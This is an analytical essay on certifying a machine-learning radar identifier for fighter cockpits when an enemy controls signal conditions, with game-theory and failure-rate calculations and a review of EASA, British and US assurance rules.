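Airline crews already deal with false alarms caused by hostile signals. False satellite navigation signals can make an airliner's terrain warning system calculate that the aircraft is near a mountain when it is not. EASA's *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations* (July 2026) reported false "pull up" warnings during cruise, descent, approach and landing, some of which led to steep, uncoordinated climbs. Terrain warnings take priority over traffic alerts, so a false one can displace a real traffic alert. IFALPA (2025), the international pilots' federation, says wrong positions can also prevent the system from giving a warning that the crew needs.

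Crews learn to distrust the terrain warning system even if the people sending spoofed GPS signals are not aiming at airliners. The GPS Spoofing Workgroup (2024) advises crews to switch off the system's look-ahead function at cruising altitude to prevent false alerts, if they have an approved procedure for it. It calls the number of false alerts "astounding" and warns of "increasing normalization of risk". A commercial pilot told KEYT, an American broadcaster, that crews sometimes have to silence the terrain alarms with a switch.

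The simulator study *A View from the Cockpit* lists "push crew to switch systems off" among the attacker's means. The 30 Airbus pilots who took part knew the study concerned cyber attacks, but not which attacks to expect or when. When a false terrain warning sounded on approach, 20 of them broke off the landing. Of those 20, 11 switched the warning system off before their second attempt.

False traffic alerts had a stronger effect. Pilots obeyed an average of more than four false commands to climb or descend before they reduced the system's sensitivity. By the end, 15 had limited it to advisory alerts and 11 had turned it off. Their choices were reasonable given the false commands, but they also lost the system's protection against real aircraft. A fighter pilot who silences a radar monitor after a dozen false alarms would likewise get no warning from it when a real missile battery switches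 on.

### A small game between the pilot and the enemy

Game theory can help work out how often the pilot should trust the alarm, because the enemy and the pilot each respond to what the other is likely to do. Suppose the enemy sends either a novel signal, such as a reserve mode, or an ordinary one. The pilot either heeds alarms, by discarding the assistant's advice and evading, or ignores them. The monitor always detects the novel signal but sometimes raises a false alarm on an ordinary one.

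As before, the pilot loses 1 point for evading needlessly, 2 for evading a real threat and 10 for ignoring one. The enemy gains whatever the pilot loses, minus 3 points if it uses the novel signal, because the air force can then record the signal and update its library.

| | Pilot heeds alarms | Pilot ignores alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy sends a novel signal | Pilot −2, enemy −1 | Pilot −10, enemy +7 |
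| Enemy sends an ordinary signal | Pilot −1, enemy +1 | Pilot 0, enemy 0 |

No fixed pair of choices is stable. If the pilot always heeds alarms, the enemy does better with ordinary signals. The pilot then does better by ignoring alarms, but once the pilot ignores them, the enemy does better with novel signals, and the pilot has reason to heed alarms again. In the stable solution, both sides randomize between their choices, with probabilities such that neither can gain by changing.

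Let q be the probability that the enemy sends the novel signal. The pilot does equally well either way when

−2q − 1(1 − q) = −10q, so q = 1/9, or about 11%

Let h be the probability that the pilot heeds alarms. The enemy does equally well either way when

−1h + 7(1 − h) = 1h, so h = 7/9, or about 78%

The pilot's average loss is 10q, or about 1.1 points. The enemy uses the novel signal just often enough to leave the pilot undecided about evading, so its 11% equals the threshold at which evading became worthwhile in the earlier example.

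If a is the pilot's loss from heeding a false alarm, b the loss from heeding a real one and c the loss from ignoring a real one, the pilot's average loss is ac / (a + c − b). Varying these losses shows which improvements matter most.

| Change | Enemy sends the novel signal | Pilot heeds alarms | Pilot's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 78% | 1.1 |
| Enemy sets off extra false alarms, so heeding them costs 4 | 33% | 58% | 3.3 |
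| Better fallback, so heeding a false alarm costs 0.2 | 2% | 85% | 0.2 |
| Better evasion, so heeding a real alarm costs 1 | 10% | 70% | 1.0 |

Deliberate false alarms triple the pilot's loss, even though the monitor still detects every novel signal. They make heeding alarms so harmful that the pilot ignores more of them, which lets the enemy use the novel signal more often. Reducing the harm from a false alarm helps much more than improving evasion. In this game, an air force should therefore prefer a response that keeps most of the assistant's help, such as a short list, to one that silences the assistant.

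The numbers are invented, and a real enemy would not know exactly what the pilot stands to lose from each choice. Real pilots would not choose at random how to respond to each alarm, though a squadron could vary its rules from mission to mission. If the squadron told pilots to ignore alarms in certain areas and the enemy found out, the enemy would send its novel signals there.

The solution also depends on the enemy wanting to keep the novel signal secret. Secrecy may no longer matter on the first day of a war. If revealing the signal lowers the enemy's score by less than 1 point in the original game, the enemy does better by using it whatever the pilot does, and the pilot should heed every alarm.

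## What a certificate still claims when the enemy chooses the conditions

An authority has to decide what it can certify about a cockpit assistant before knowing which signals the enemy will send. A certification claim covers both how the system behaves and the assumptions behind that claim. For learned software, the claim is that failures stay below a stated rate as long as conditions stay inside the ODD. Hodge and colleagues treat safety claims in general as conditional in this way, and warn against assuming that the guarantees still hold once a system has left its ODD.

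Suppose a certificate states that the radar identifier fails on at most one signal in 1,000 inside the ODD. On a mission the fighter meets three million pulses a second, three times the ODD's limit, and the identifier mistakes a guidance radar for a harmless one. This error doesn't disprove the claim, which covers only traffic within the limit. The authority can leave the certificate unchanged, even though the pilot is in as much danger as if the claim had been false.

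Copied signals are worse for the certificate because a decoy that imitates a known radar stays inside the ODD. If enough decoys fool the identifier, the certificate's claim is false. The authority can avoid this by adding a condition that signals arrive in the same mix as in the test set. This makes the claim more accurate but less useful, since nobody in the cockpit can check the mix.

### What the stated rate leaves out

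The pilot cares about all failures, including those outside the domain. Let q be the share of inputs outside the domain and d the monitor's detection rate. The total failure rate is

(1 − q)·a + q·[d·b + (1 − d)·c]

Here a is the failure rate inside the domain, including failures that false alarms cause. Outside the domain, b is the failure rate after an alarm and c is the failure rate when the monitor misses the input. The table uses illustrative values of a = 0.001, b = 0.01 and c = 0.3.

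| Share outside the domain (q) | Detection rate (d) | Total failure rate | Share of failures that occur inside the domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 0.0014 | 72% |
| 1% | 50% | 0.0025 | 39% |
| 50% | 90% | 0.020 | 2.5% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.078 | 0.6% |

The certificate states only a. In the top row, which might describe peacetime, a accounts for most of the failures. In the bottom row, the total is more than 50 times higher, and a contributes almost nothing to it. Halving a through better data and training would cut this total by 0.3%, while halving c would cut it by almost half. A developer might reduce c by having the assistant list several possible radars instead of one.

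A developer can also improve the certificate while making the pilot worse off. Suppose the developer removes some difficult conditions from the ODD, which halves a to 0.0005 but raises q from 1% to 5%. With a 90% detection rate, the total failure rate rises from 0.0014 to 0.0024. An air force comparing two certificates therefore needs to know how often each one would apply.

### Habits and means

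In peacetime an air force can estimate q and d by recording signals on ordinary flights. In war the enemy partly controls both. It raises q by switching on reserve modes and lowers d by making new signals resemble familiar ones. But civil radars and the pilot's route also affect q, and the air force can lower q again by adding the new signals to the training data and the ODD.

Past frequencies do not determine these numbers. If 10,000 hours of peacetime flying give a q of 1%, that figure estimates how often unfamiliar signals appear while the enemy is hiding its reserve modes. Another 10,000 peacetime hours would make the estimate more precise but no more relevant to the first day of a war.

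If the authority assumes nothing about the enemy, the only safe bound is the largest of the three failure rates, here c, or 30%. It can do better with assumptions about the enemy's means instead of its habits. Suppose intelligence officers conclude that the enemy has too few radars with reserve modes to produce more than 20% of signals, and testers find no way to push the detection rate below 60%. The total failure rate is then at most

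0.8 × 0.001 + 0.2 × (0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.3) = 0.026

This rate is 26 times the one on the certificate, but it is a better estimate of the danger in combat. Either assumption can still be wrong, because the enemy may have hidden some radars, and a red team's failure to find a trick is weak evidence that none exists.

Even a perfect monitor would not restore the peacetime rate. If half of the inputs are outside the domain and the monitor detects all of them, the total failure rate is 0.0055, about four times the rate in the top row, because b is ten times a. The wartime failure rate therefore has a minimum that depends on what the pilot can do after an alarm.

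### Average-case and worst-case claims

According to *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026), test evidence comes from testing a particular item under particular conditions, at sampled points and with particular measures. It supports a claim about the fielded system only as far as each of these matches operations. For the radar identifier, the item tested is one version of the model, and the weakest match is usually between the test signals and the enemy's signals.

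An average-case claim puts an upper limit on the failure rate over a stated distribution of inputs. If 4,603 independent recordings from that distribution produce no failure, the true rate is at most 0.001, with 99% confidence. The developer also needs evidence that signals in service will follow the same distribution. For a radar identifier, the enemy can invalidate that evidence overnight by changing the signals.

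A worst-case claim limits the failure rate for every option in a stated set U:

max E_Q[L(f(x), y)] ≤ w, over all Q in U

Each Q is a distribution of signals that the enemy could produce, L is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and w is the promised limit. Because the claim covers every mixture in U, the developer no longer has to know how often the enemy uses each kind of signal, but the claim needs more evidence. Suppose U contains 50 kinds of signal and their mixtures, and the developer wants to show that the identifier fails on at most 1% of each kind, with 99% confidence in all 50 results together. That takes 848 failure-free recordings of each kind, or 42,400 in total, compared with 459 for an average-case claim of 1%.

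The enemy's 51st kind of signal is still outside U. Engineers can sometimes replace sampling with a mathematical proof, for example that no shift of up to five microseconds in a radar's pulse interval changes the model's answer for a given recording. Such a proof covers infinitely many signals, including ones that nobody has recorded, but only if their pulse intervals are within five microseconds of the recorded one. The guidance radar that cut its interval from 800 microseconds to 600 would be far outside that range.

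A claim can also allow for some difference between testing and war. The limit on detecting copies depended on the total variation distance between two distributions, and the same inequality applies to failures. If the distance between the test distribution P and the wartime distribution Q is at most t, then

failure rate under Q ≤ failure rate under P + t

If the rate in testing is 0.001 and the distance t is 0.1, the wartime rate is at most 0.101. Even this moderate allowance for the enemy makes the guarantee about 100 times weaker. Someone must also justify the value of t, which again requires judging what the enemy can do.

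### How EASA limits its claims

Civil authorities assign software an assurance level according to how much harm its failure could cause. EASA initially refuses learned components at the highest levels. The difficulty of testing for very rare failures helps explain this caution. For a failure that would destroy a large airliner, the usual limit is one per billion flight hours. To demonstrate that rate with 99% confidence by testing alone, engineers would need about 4.6 billion flight hours without such a failure, which would take one aircraft more than 500,000 years of continuous flying. Developers of ordinary software can rely instead on tracing code to requirements, but that doesn't work for a learned model.

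EASA finds that some applicants are moving back towards AI based on explicit knowledge and rules because of aviation's safety standards. A radar identifier of this kind would be closer to the old threat library.

The identifier's level would depend on whether the authority counts missile hits as well as accidents. The identifier doesn't control the aircraft, so if only accidents count, a wrong answer may seem minor. If missile hits also count, the same answer could lead to the loss of the aircraft, and EASA's limit would probably rule the identifier out. A military authority that borrows the civil levels has to decide whether to count missile hits before it can assign a meaningful level.

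Objectives SA-02 and SA-03 in EASA's guidance make in-service checks on the ODD's assumptions part of a continuous safety assessment. A learned system's protection against attack may degrade unusually fast, so applicants have reason to check often.

These checks work less well in combat. An air force can count how often pulse density exceeds the ODD's limit, but to measure the failure rate it has to know which identifications were wrong. Engineers can compare a runway camera's output with the aircraft's recorded track after a landing, but if the identifier classifies a guidance radar as harmless and the battery does not fire, perhaps nobody learns of the mistake. If a missile destroys the aircraft, its recordings are lost too, so the worst failures may be missing from the data.

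### British clearances beyond the evidence

Judging whether the evidence supports a claim is only part of deciding whether to field a system, which also depends on operational need, cost and schedule. Air forces have long made such decisions with incomplete evidence, and British military regulation sets out how.

Before a British military aircraft enters service, it normally needs a release to service, a document that defines its permitted configurations and operating limits. Under Issue 8 of *RA 1300*, the governing regulation, the limits apply "from peacetime training to war". Engineers responsible for the aircraft's airworthiness recommend the release, and a separate release-to-service authority signs it on behalf of the senior commander responsible for the flying.

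The regulation provides two clearances for cases in which the ordinary evidence or level of safety is missing.

| | Operational emergency clearance | Clearance with limited evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | Risk to life is likely to exceed the level in the aircraft's safety target | The full safety assessment is missing, but the available evidence suggests that the aircraft meets its target |
| Use | Actual or potential enemy action, other life-threatening emergencies, related training, and contingency planning or trials | Flying within the limits of the release |
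| Who signs | The release-to-service authority authorises it, and the operating duty holder, a senior commander, enables it | The release-to-service authority, or the defence secretary if it covers a whole aircraft |
| How long | A defined period for a given activity, with a review at least every 12 months | Normally up to five years, with a review at least every 12 months |

The release-to-service authority can delegate changes to an officer of at least colonel's rank or equivalent. A clearance with limited evidence does not replace certification of the design, and it can run beyond five years only through a further regulatory procedure.

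The current version is Issue 9, which the government's page for *Regulatory Article (RA) 1300* (2014) dates to 28 November 2025. The consultation draft that preceded it, the MAA's *Release To Service and Equipment Not Basic to the Air System*, kept the same signatories and time limits. (The MAA is the Military Aviation Authority, Britain's regulator of military flying.)

The radar identifier would suit a clearance with limited evidence if the gaps in its recordings probably do not push the risk above the target. It would suit an emergency clearance if a commander knows that the risk is higher but needs the identifier anyway. The duty holder should also state which operation the emergency clearance covers. Naming the operation helps when the assistant faces a particular enemy, because intelligence officers can estimate that enemy's means more easily than those of every possible opponent.

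Writing enemy behaviour into a domain also creates a practical difficulty under the regulation. Aircrew should be able to follow any limit they have to observe by using the aircraft's controls and displays or standard procedures, with allowance for their workload. A pilot can easily follow a maximum altitude, but not a maximum of five decoys for each radar, because the pilot has no way to count them. The regulation suggests using a procedure when a limit is unobservable, so a squadron could plan routes away from areas where intelligence officers expect many decoys, though this would depend on the intelligence being right.

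### American risk acceptance

Under MIL-STD-882E, the Pentagon's standard for system safety, engineers rate each hazard by its severity and probability, which together make the risk high, serious, medium or low. An official with the right authority must formally accept the risk before the system exposes people to it. Pentagon policy has traditionally reserved high risks for the acquisition chief of the service concerned and serious risks for the executive in charge of a group of programmes. Programme managers could accept the rest. Accepting a high or serious risk also requires the agreement of a users' representative.

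The acceptance has no standard expiry date, but officials must reconsider it if later evidence shows the risk has changed. This is more flexible than a fixed review, but it depends on someone noticing the change.

The standard also notes that engineers cannot derive the failure probability of a software function from historical data. It therefore requires them to judge software partly by how much control the software has over hazardous functions, and to develop and test it more rigorously where that control and the possible harm are greater. Engineers then do not have to invent a value for q, but the official who signs still does not know how often an enemy would deceive the identifier.

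Newer American guidance deals more directly with learned models. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) examines the Pentagon's pathway for buying software and finds the pathway's core documents less specific about how to accept AI whose performance varies with conditions. Supplementary guidance from the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office adds AI-specific measures and calls for tests across an operational envelope, which resembles an ODD. An official could use these tests to find the conditions in which the identifier fails, even without an estimate of how often the enemy would create them.

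### Britain's directive on dependable AI

*Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936), published by the British Ministry of Defence in 2024, contains the most direct military treatment of the operational design domain. The ministry calls it its principal policy framework for adopting AI safely and responsibly. It would apply to a cockpit assistant on a British fighter, but not to one on a Rafale or Gripen flown by another air force.

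According to the directive, AI cannot be expected to be reliable outside its ODD, and nobody can guarantee that it will be error-free within it. The approved ODD is the environment in which the AI has shown acceptable performance, and operators must monitor whether the AI is still inside it. So far, this is the same conditional claim as in civil aviation.

JSP 936 also requires developers to demonstrate safe behaviour on inputs from outside the ODD. Assurance must cover reasonably foreseeable departures from the ODD, and the directive notes that in defence these may include departures an adversary causes. The project must consider whether the system should then fail safe or keep operating. In terms of the formula, JSP 936 requires evidence about b and c as well as a, so a claim that meets it is considerably more useful in combat than one that covers only behaviour inside the ODD.

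People can disagree about how much "reasonably" covers. An air force can reasonably expect that reserve modes exist, even though nobody can list the pulses of an unknown one. Developers could therefore test the identifier on invented radars and measure how it responds, although the enemy's real signals may be harder to identify.

How senior the approver must be depends on the system's ethical risk, which is rated on the assumption that planned safeguards work as intended. The most serious risks go to the ministry's Second Permanent Under-Secretary (a senior civil servant) or, in exceptional cases, to ministers. Minor ones stay with the part of the ministry that runs the project. The directive sets no expiry date for an approval, but requires monitoring at an appropriate rate and an annual statement of ethical assurance from each major part of the ministry. If a system behaves outside acceptable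 bounds in operation, its users must take it out of service until someone with the right level of authority has reviewed it.

JSP 936 lets projects that cannot meet every requirement adapt the requirements, provided they assess and manage the additional risk. Where a fast-changing environment causes considerable uncertainty, the risk owners must understand it and explain it to everyone involved in operating the system, which for a radar identifier includes the pilots.

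The directive also permits a comparison with the older technology or human decisions that the AI replaces, so the project may be able to argue that the risk is no greater than before. This argument looks attractive because pilots already accept mistakes from threat libraries. If the learned identifier did better than a threat library both inside and outside the domain, it would be the better choice whatever the enemy did.

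But a library can report an unfamiliar radar as unknown. Suppose the library fails on 1% of signals inside the domain and 5% outside, while the learned identifier fails on 0.1% inside and 15.5% outside. (The last figure follows from the earlier values of b and c with a 50% detection rate.) The learned identifier has the lower total only if

0.001(1 − q) + 0.155q < 0.01(1 − q) + 0.05q

This holds when q is below about 8%. The identifier could pass the comparison in peacetime and fail it in war, so a fair test would compare the two systems separately on familiar signals and on signals meant to deceive them.

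The ministry describes parts of JSP 936 as an ideal end state because many supporting tools are still in development. Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow reviewed the directive's requirements in June 2026 and identified eight areas of difficulty, including managing evidence, according to PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*. The directive is therefore better evidence of what the ministry wants from a certificate than of what projects can already deliver.

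### A claim that lapses on contact

An authority could declare that pilots may rely on the identifier until the fighter meets a new threat. This would reflect the limits of the test data. It would also leave the decision about whether to keep relying on the identifier to the cockpit, where information about a new threat first appears.

It is difficult for a monitor to recognise the threat as new. If it detects only 50% of new signals, the claim will still appear valid for the other half. False alarms make the claim lapse when it should still hold. If a fighter receives 1,000 familiar signals on a flight and the monitor wrongly flags 5% of them, the claim will lapse on practically every flight. Even with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the claim would survive only 37% of flights (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), assuming the alarms are independent.

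An enemy could also end the claim with a cheap transmitter. The authority can reduce the damage by making the claim lapse only for the signal in question, so that the pilot keeps the assistant's help with other radars. This limit then works more like a cockpit rule than a condition on the whole certificate.

### A claim dated to a threat library

Another option is to tie the claim to a particular edition of the library. For example, the claim could be that the identifier fails on at most 1% of signals from each radar in the March edition, with an expiry date in June. Testers can check the failure rate for each radar, and a pilot can check the expiry date without knowing anything about the enemy's signals.

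The British release to service can already include such a claim. Secret limits can go in a classified supplement with its own issue number, which the authority could replace without rewriting the rest of the release. Temporary clearances can apply to a particular software load.

The right expiry date for a certificate depends on how quickly threats change. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* warns that a system that tested well can fail six months into operational use, for reasons that include adversaries adapting. If important new signals appear at random, on average once every six months, the chance that none has appeared after t months is e^(−t/6).

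| Age of the library | Chance that no important new signal has appeared |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 85% |
| 3 months | 61% |
| 12 months | 14% |

On these assumptions, a review every 12 months is far too slow for the threat library, even if it suits the aircraft's structure. Shorter expiry dates help only if the air force can supply updates in time, and updates have often taken months. The enemy may also save its changes for the first day of a war, and a claim dated the previous week could then fail at once. An authority should therefore let commanders suspend the claim before it expires.

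### A claim limited to flight safety

The most durable claim is that the assistant does not endanger the aircraft by interfering with its other systems. The British regulation has a category for this called "Switch-on only", under which crews may operate the equipment within defined limits but must not rely on it to work correctly. Engineers can support this claim by testing the aircraft's power supply, computers and displays, and a new enemy radar doesn't affect the result.

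Taken literally, however, the category leaves no reason to carry the identifier. Pilots may also rely on the identifier despite the category. The West Point cadets sometimes changed their answers even when the researchers described the adviser as still in testing.

A related limitation, "Not to be relied upon", allows partial reliance. The MAA's example is a moving map that crews must not use as their only source for the aircraft's position. An authority could similarly forbid pilots to treat a radar as harmless solely because the identifier labels it so. Pilots could still act on the identifier's warnings, but would need another source before dismissing a possible threat. JSP 936 likewise asks projects to identify alternative sources of information when AI advises an operator.

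This limitation addresses the mistake most likely to lead a pilot into a missile's range. It does not stop decoys from driving pilots away. The second source may also be wrong, and in combat a pilot may have too little time to consult it.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | How an enemy can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Lapses on contact with a new threat | Detection and false-alarm rates on new and familiar signals | Send signals that the monitor misses, or cause alarms deliberately |
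| Dated to a threat library | Failure rates for each listed radar | Switch on reserve modes after the issue date, or copy a listed radar |
| Limited to flight safety | Tests for interference with the aircraft's other systems | Deceive the pilot without disturbing the aircraft |

Only the flight-safety claim suits a signature that lasts for years. A dated claim is a better basis for relying on the identifier's answers, provided the authority keeps the claim's validity period short and forbids pilots to dismiss a threat on the identifier's answer alone. The release-to-service authority could sign the flight-safety claim, and a commander with current intelligence could sign each dated supplement and accept the remaining risk for a named operation.
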